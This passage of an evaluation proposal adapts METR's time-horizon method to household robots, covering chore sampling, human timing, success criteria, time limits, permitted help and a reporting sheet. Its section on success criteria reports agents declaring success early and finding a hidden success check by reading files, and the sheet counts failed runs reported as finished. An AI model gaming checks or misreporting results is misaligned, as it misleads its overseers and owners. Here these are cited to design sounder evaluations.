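| Calculation | METR's success curve | nothing |

### Choosing the chores and the homes

A time horizon depends on the population of tasks used to measure it. METR concedes that the population its software suite represents is not well defined, so other reasonable choices could produce quite different trends. The population of household chores is easier to define. Researchers could ask a few hundred households to log every chore for a week, with its rough length, and then draw chores at random from the logs. Clearing the table would come up more often than washing the curtains. Short chores would outnumber long ones, so the researchers would draw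 equal numbers from five length bands, centred on 15 seconds and on 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes.

Benchmark developers usually choose tasks to cover a range of skills rather than to reflect how often people want them done. *PAIR* (2026), a simulated test of robots in smart homes, started from 871 survey requests that combined a connected device with physical work. It removed 327 that its simulator could not run, then 148 more, most of which involved handing something to a person, notifying the user or wiping a surface. From the remaining 396, it picked 40 that covered the available devices and skills, regardless of how often people had asked for each. This is a sensible way to test a range of skills, but a time horizon for those 40 tasks would not describe the 871 requests, let alone housework in general, where wiping surfaces is a large part of the job.

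The robot should also be tested in homes it hasn't seen before. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) describes the CHORES benchmark as splitting 191,568 simulated houses ten to one between training and testing. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) explains that RoboCasa365 tests general-purpose agents in ten unfamiliar kitchens, while its standard leaderboard tests trained policies in the 2,500 kitchens used for their training. Two RoboCasa365 scores may therefore differ in whether they show any transfer to new homes.

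Testing an agent in one unfamiliar home is not enough to measure its success rate reliably. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested an agent built on the model Gemma in ten additional simulated homes, with 15 to 19 tasks in each. The agent passed 73 of 174 tasks (42%), but its results in single homes ranged from 4 of 17 (24%) to 10 of 19 (53%), and a developer who had tested only one home could have reported any rate in that range. With so few tasks per home, chance alone could produce a range that wide, so the results don't prove that some homes are harder. In two homes, the office was so dark that the perception software discarded a mug it was meant to find, which would probably never happen in a well-lit laboratory.

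The proposal therefore uses 40 homes and one chore of each length in every home, for a total of 200 runs.

### Who is timed

METR times people who know the field but have no context specific to the task (Kwa et al.). For housework, this could be a professional cleaner who has never been in the home. A resident already knows where the plates go and which cloth is for the floor, so timing a resident would make the chore look shorter than it is for a newcomer. The cleaner and the robot should get the same short tour and the same instruction. Similarly, in Rivière and Denain's bedroom task, somebody may show or tell the robot where each kind of item belongs.

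Three cleaners would each do every chore separately, and a chore's human time would be the geometric mean of their times. Several cleaners are needed because individuals vary widely, as ErnestScribbler found in METR's data. One chore of each length takes about 85 minutes in total, so timing three cleaners in 40 homes would take some 170 hours, a small fraction of what METR needed for its original suite.

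Resetting the room takes more work than timing the chores. Each cleaner and the robot must start with the same dirty plates in roughly the same places, so staff would photograph the room before the first attempt and recreate the mess before every later one. The researchers also drop any chore that none of the three cleaners can complete, such as running a broken dishwasher, before the robot tries it.

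The human time for a chore should exclude time spent waiting for a machine, when a person is free to do something else. A load of laundry may take two hours from start to finish but only five minutes of a person's attention, so its human time should be five minutes. If the wait counted, a robot could be credited with a two-hour horizon for pressing a button and waiting.

### What counts as success

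Rivière and Denain give specific criteria for chores. Their robot may spill a little water when it waters plants but should avoid the leaves and the furniture. It must take out the rubbish without tearing the bag, and it must not badly overcook pasta. Folded laundry passes if an average person would find it satisfactory, even if the robot took ten times as long as a person.

The proposal would add a written list of success criteria for each chore before anyone attempts it. For clearing a table, the list might require every dish to be in the dishwasher and no visible food on the table, but allow a few crumbs on the floor. Any broken object, burn, flood or injury would make the run a failure, however much of the chore the robot had finished. The same list would apply to the human cleaners, who also sometimes break glasses.

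Neither the robot nor its software should decide whether a run succeeded. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that agents often declare success too early, and that automatic judges tend to report success when the images are ambiguous. It also cites a study in which agents found a hidden success check by reading files that no physical robot could read. In RoboCasa365, the environment gives agents the check's source code and the current values of the conditions it tests. In a real home, two people could inspect the room afterwards without being told whether a robot or a cleaner had done the work.

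The time limit can greatly change a robot's measured success rate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a system that succeeded in 47.1% of its runs on RoboDojo, the tabletop benchmark. Under the benchmark's own step limit, the rate was 1.0%, because 97 of the 99 successes came too late. A longer limit doesn't always help, though. *MotorMind* (2026) describes software that lets general-purpose models control a robot arm. The arm succeeded in 66.7% of runs with a limit of either 300 or 450 seconds, 50% with 900 seconds, and 60% with an hour. Chance may explain part of this, but a robot that keeps going after it has finished a task can also spoil its work.

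The clock also has to run while the robot computes, as the RoboClock tests showed. In the simulated tasks of *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026), an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 0% of the time when the simulator counted all its computing time and 46.1% when it counted only a hundredth. People operating the robot succeeded 85.4% of the time with their time counted in full.

The proposal sets the main time limit at ten times what a person takes to do the chore, with a minimum of five minutes. Without the minimum, a model that needs 30 seconds for each decision would get only five decisions in a chore that takes a person 15 seconds. It would fail because of a fixed delay that hardly matters in an hour-long chore, and such failures would flatten the success curve. For chores that somebody is waiting on, evaluators would also report how many runs finished within twice the time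 a person takes.

### Permitted help and resets

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* advises evaluators to decide in advance which assistance and interruptions to permit and how to count them. It notes that a long run doesn't show that a chore was delegated if a person had to keep repairing the robot's plan.

In the proposal, the robot may ask about the household's preferences, such as whether a cracked bowl should go in the bin, because a new cleaner would ask too. Evaluators count these questions. Nobody may move an object into the robot's reach, tell it how to grasp something or take over by remote control. If anyone does any of these, the run counts as a failure in the horizon calculation, even if the robot then finishes the chore.

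This rule matters for robots that already work commercially. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but it also told Rivière and Denain that many unusual situations required remote control. Customers may be happy with that arrangement, but the remote operator's work isn't evidence of how long a chore the robot can finish by itself.

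Staff don't reset anything during a run, so a plate that falls to the floor stays there until the robot picks it up. Between runs, staff restore the room and may charge the robot, but they may recalibrate it only once per home, on arrival. An operator stands at the emergency stop throughout each run. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* treats this as part of a reasonable minimum protocol for real robots, along with a fixed limit on clock time and a person who judges the physical result.

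### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a robot goes through this test and gets the results below. All the numbers are invented.

| Human time of the chore | Successes in 40 runs | Success rate | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 36 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 4 minutes | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 16 minutes | 10 | 25% | −1.10 |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 10% | −2.20 |

Each row is two doublings longer than the row above it, and the logit falls by 1.10 each time. The slope *β* is therefore 1.10/2, or about 0.55. The 50% horizon is 4 minutes, and the 80% horizon follows from METR's formula:

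*t*₈₀ = 4 minutes × 2^(−1.39/0.55) ≈ 42 seconds

The robot has a 50% chance of completing a chore that takes a person four minutes. The chance rises to 80% for chores that take about 42 seconds and to 95% for those that take around six seconds, barely enough time to put a cup in a sink. Real results would scatter around the curve.

A second invented robot shows why evaluators should publish the slope. Its success rates at the same five lengths are 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%. Its 50% horizon is also 4 minutes, but its slope, *β*, is about 0.1, well below the 0.25 at which METR stops treating a horizon as meaningful. The formula gives it an 80% horizon of less than 0.02 seconds. Length hardly affects this robot's chances, so its owner would learn more from a list of the chores it can and can't do than from its time horizon.

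### How many runs are enough

Tests with real robots often use ten trials. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), a study of humanoids that carry things together, each team attempted its task ten times and succeeded between 7 and 10 times. Four robots carrying a table succeeded 8 times. By Wilson's method, which suits small samples, that result is compatible with a true success rate from 49% to 94%. Even the best and worst results are hard to tell apart, because the interval for 7 successes runs from 40% to 89% and the interval for 10 starts at 72%.

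The uncertainty grows when evaluators convert such a result into a horizon. Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 runs at a 42-second chore, and its *β* is known to be 0.55. The best estimate of its 50% horizon is 4 minutes, but the interval runs from 40 seconds to 24 minutes.

Testing at several lengths is much more informative. For the invented robot in the worked example, a standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

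| Runs at each of five lengths | Total runs | 50% horizon (estimate 4 minutes) | 80% horizon (estimate 42 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1.7 to 9.6 minutes | 12 seconds to 2.5 minutes |
| 40 | 200 | 2.6 to 6.2 minutes | 22 to 79 seconds |
| 100 | 500 | 3.0 to 5.3 minutes | 28 to 63 seconds |

Forty runs at each length seems a reasonable compromise. If the robot works at a fifth of human speed, one set of five chores takes about seven hours, and running one set in each of 40 homes takes about 284 hours. The 64-minute chores account for three quarters of that time, but without them an evaluator would have little evidence about where a better robot starts to fail.

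The intervals assume that every run is independent, so repeating one chore in one kitchen is a poor way to reach 40 runs. If the correlation between repeated runs is 0.5, ten repeats in one home carry about as much information as 1.8 runs in different homes, and ten repeats in each of four homes carry about as much as seven. Some repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but evaluators should run them in addition to the 40. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that results for the same task vary with the person who sets up the trial, so staff should also rotate between homes.

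### One shirt and ten minutes of vacuuming

Folding one shirt may be harder for a robot than vacuuming for ten minutes. Robots that clean floors are already common in homes, while robots that fold clothes are still slow. A person may need only 20 seconds to fold the shirt, so on a scale that measures difficulty by human time, vacuuming would be far harder because it takes 30 times as long.

METR's rule about separable work resolves part of the contradiction. Cleaning one strip of carpet barely depends on how the robot cleaned the last one, so much of the vacuuming is a short task done many times. But the rule doesn't explain why the shirt is hard. Cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it, and that difficulty has little to do with how long the task takes a person.

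Nguyen and Fithian see robotics as a promising field for measures like the time horizon, but they warn that "the best task annotation may not be human time". They don't propose a replacement, but they describe a general procedure for comparing candidates. Researchers would first use the record of which robots passed which tasks to estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every robot together. Next they would fit a curve that relates difficulty to the candidate scale, such as minutes or steps. Finally they would convert each robot's ability into the point on that scale where the robot has a 50% chance of success.

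On a good scale, chores with higher values must be harder, and doubling the value should add a similar amount of difficulty anywhere on the scale. The invented numbers below show how four candidate scales might treat the two chores.

| Scale | Fold one shirt | Vacuum one room |
|---|---|---|
| Human time, by hand | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Time of a person operating the robot | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
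| Required steps | 6 | 1 or 200 |
| Estimated difficulty (average chore = 0) | 1.5 | −1.0 |

**Step count** depends on what counts as a step. Vacuuming is one step if the robot has a vacuuming skill and 200 if each stroke counts. Evaluators should count the steps the chore requires rather than the steps the robot takes, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as Wang, Wen and colleagues note.

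Steps also vary in difficulty. In *RoboTeam* (2026), AI agents controlled groups of simulated robot arms. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the median relay task had only seven steps, but every handover failed at least once. The median mosaic task had 162 steps and a failure rate of 23%. The agents eventually completed eight of nine relays and five of nine mosaics, so the longer tasks were harder to complete even though their individual steps were easier. The relays succeeded because a simulated arm can pick up a dropped cube and try again. If the arms were passing wine glasses, one drop could break the glass, and the seven-step task would be the greater concern.

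**A teleoperator's time** is how long a skilled person takes to do the chore by controlling the same robot remotely. This time reflects the robot's clumsy gripper and lack of touch, so in the invented example it narrows the gap between the shirt and the vacuuming from 30-fold to threefold. BEHAVIOR already has such times for all its tasks. They also help explain failures, because a robot policy is unlikely to fold a shirt if an expert can't do it with the same arms.

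But teleoperator time depends on the robot. A better gripper might cut the operator's time for the shirt from four minutes to one. If the robot's policy improved just as much, it would succeed at more chores, but its measured horizon would not grow because the operator would also finish those chores faster. Teleoperator time is therefore useful for studying one robot but poor for comparing robots from different companies.

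**Estimated difficulty** should fit the results best because it is calculated from them. However, it has no natural unit, and estimating it requires many robots to attempt the same chores. It also assumes that one number can describe a robot's ability. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* casts doubt on this assumption by reporting that, of 23 models that ranked in the top three on at least one robot benchmark, 13 ranked in the bottom half on another. A single time horizon isn't useful for describing a robot that is excellent at handling cloth but very bad at handling dishes.

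Human time still seems the best scale for the headline figure, because owners can understand it and it doesn't depend on the robot. Evaluators should also record the operator's time and the required steps for at least a sample of the chores, and check all three measures against estimated difficulty. Once they have enough runs, they should fit separate curves for cloth, dishes and floors. If human time predicts success only within these groups, a single horizon for "chores" would mostly reflect the mix of chores in the sample.

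### Four conditions that software agents enjoy

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes much of the success of software agents to four conditions, all of which are weaker or missing for robots.

| Condition | Coding agent | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Native interface | reads and writes text and code directly | infers the scene from partial, noisy sensors, and acts through motors with delays and errors |
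| Verifiable outcomes | runs tests that give fast, repeatable answers | needs slow and costly checks that are hard to repeat |
| Abundant data | learns from decades of public code | learns mostly from data that somebody must collect with a robot |
| Cheap environments | practises in sandboxes that developers can copy and reset | practises in real rooms that need resetting, or in simulators that are only partly realistic |

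Robots have far less training data than coding models. OpenAI trained its original Codex model on code from 54 million public repositories. The robot data set DROID contains about 350 hours of interaction, which took 50 people on three continents a year to collect. Data on touch and force are even scarcer, although people rely on both to pull a wet plate from a stack.

Where a simulator is accurate, robots regain some of the advantages of software. A four-legged robot can learn to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes when thousands of simulated copies practise at once. Simulators are much less reliable for cloth and liquids, so robots can't get good simulated practice at much of the work in laundry, cooking and washing-up. They may therefore improve faster at some chores than at others of the same length.

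The difficulty of checking results affects training as well as testing. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a rule of thumb that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. Judging whether a bathroom is clean takes a person or a fallible camera system.

These differences are a reason not to apply METR's doubling time to robots, but they don't show that robots must improve slowly. Of the four conditions, computer use mainly lacks a native interface. Its time horizons are much shorter than those in software but have grown at a similar rate. No comparable data exist for a field in which all four conditions are weak.

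### Four levels of delegated work

Task length is one way to describe how much an owner can hand over to a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes another, based on four levels of responsibility. At the **primitive** level, a robot performs one skill, such as picking up a cup, and checks the result. At the **task** level, it combines skills to finish a job, such as making and serving coffee. At the **workflow** level, it coordinates tasks that depend on each other, such as preparing breakfast for four. At the **role** level, it has an ongoing responsibility, such as managing breakfast every day around the household's schedules and tastes.

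Robots now complete primitives and some tasks in ordinary surroundings. The company Sunday reports that one version of its model folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with a 99.1% success rate, without being adapted to each home. Dyna says its Dyna-2 model met customers' acceptance criteria 87% of the time at sites that had supplied no training data. Both figures come from the companies themselves and cover narrow work.

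There is less evidence on workflows. Dyna has shown an hour of connected work in a laundry room, and a simulated robot has completed a series of 25 tasks over more than three hours without having its memory or surroundings reset. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no benchmark that tests interdependent tasks with shared resources and deadlines, and no robot that held a role in unstructured surroundings without people fixing its work.

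A time horizon doesn't show which level a robot has reached. Scrubbing an oven and cooking a dinner might both take a person an hour, but only the dinner requires having several dishes ready at the same time. A month of breakfasts takes about ten hours of work, but most of that is separate 20-minute jobs rather than one ten-hour task. To connect those jobs, the robot has to remember who is allergic to nuts and notice that the milk is running out. The evaluator should therefore label each chore in the sample as a task or a workflow, and test roles separately over weeks.

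### A reporting sheet

An owner needs to know how a robot fails as well as how often. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) describes a user study in which participants considered whether to let a robot pour corn from a bowl into a pan. The instructions included the robot's own estimate that it would succeed 8 times in 10 and a warning that it might spill the corn on the floor or fail to pour it at all. They also included its actual record on a similar task, pouring milk, where it had succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts. An owner might accept the chance that the robot fails to pour but not the chance that it spills.

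Combining such facts into one score would hide them. The CHORES benchmark, for example, uses a score that multiplies success by efficiency:

*SEL* = *S* × *t*_min / max(*t*_min, *t*)

*S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *t* is the number of steps the robot took, and *t*_min is the smallest number possible. A robot that always succeeds but takes twice the necessary steps scores 0.5 on average. A robot that works perfectly half the time and fails the other half gets the same score, although most owners would much rather have the slow one.

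The sheet below keeps the quantities apart. Its figures belong to the invented robot from the worked example, and none describes a real product.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | chores, homes, runs and who chose them | 200 chores in 40 homes, drawn at random by an outside evaluator |
| 50% horizon | estimate and 95% interval | 4 minutes (2.6 to 6.2) |
| 80% horizon | estimate and 95% interval | 42 seconds (22 to 79) |
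| Slope | *β*, overall and by type of chore | 0.55 overall, 0.2 for cloth |
| Speed | robot's clock time divided by human time, successful runs only | median 5 |
| Interventions | number, reason and operating time between them | 60 in 220 hours, or one every 3.7 hours |
| Recovery | errors repaired well enough to continue, and false alarms | 150 of 240 errors, 12 false alarms |
| Damage | every incident, with its cost | 3 broken dishes and 5 spills, $85 in total |
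| False claims | failed runs that the robot reported as finished | 30 of 100 |
| Unseen homes | horizon there and in homes used for development | 4 minutes unseen, 11 minutes in development homes |

The sheet should also state the test conditions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* calls for reporting the model and its version, the scaffold, the robot's body and sensors, any privileged information, and whether the world paused while the model computed. If the robot's model runs on a remote server, the sheet should list the internet connection too, since an outage could stop the robot partway through washing the dishes.

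A home no longer counts as unseen once the company adds recordings from the first visit to its training data. Any later results from that kitchen should be grouped with those from the development homes, even if the family has different plates by then.
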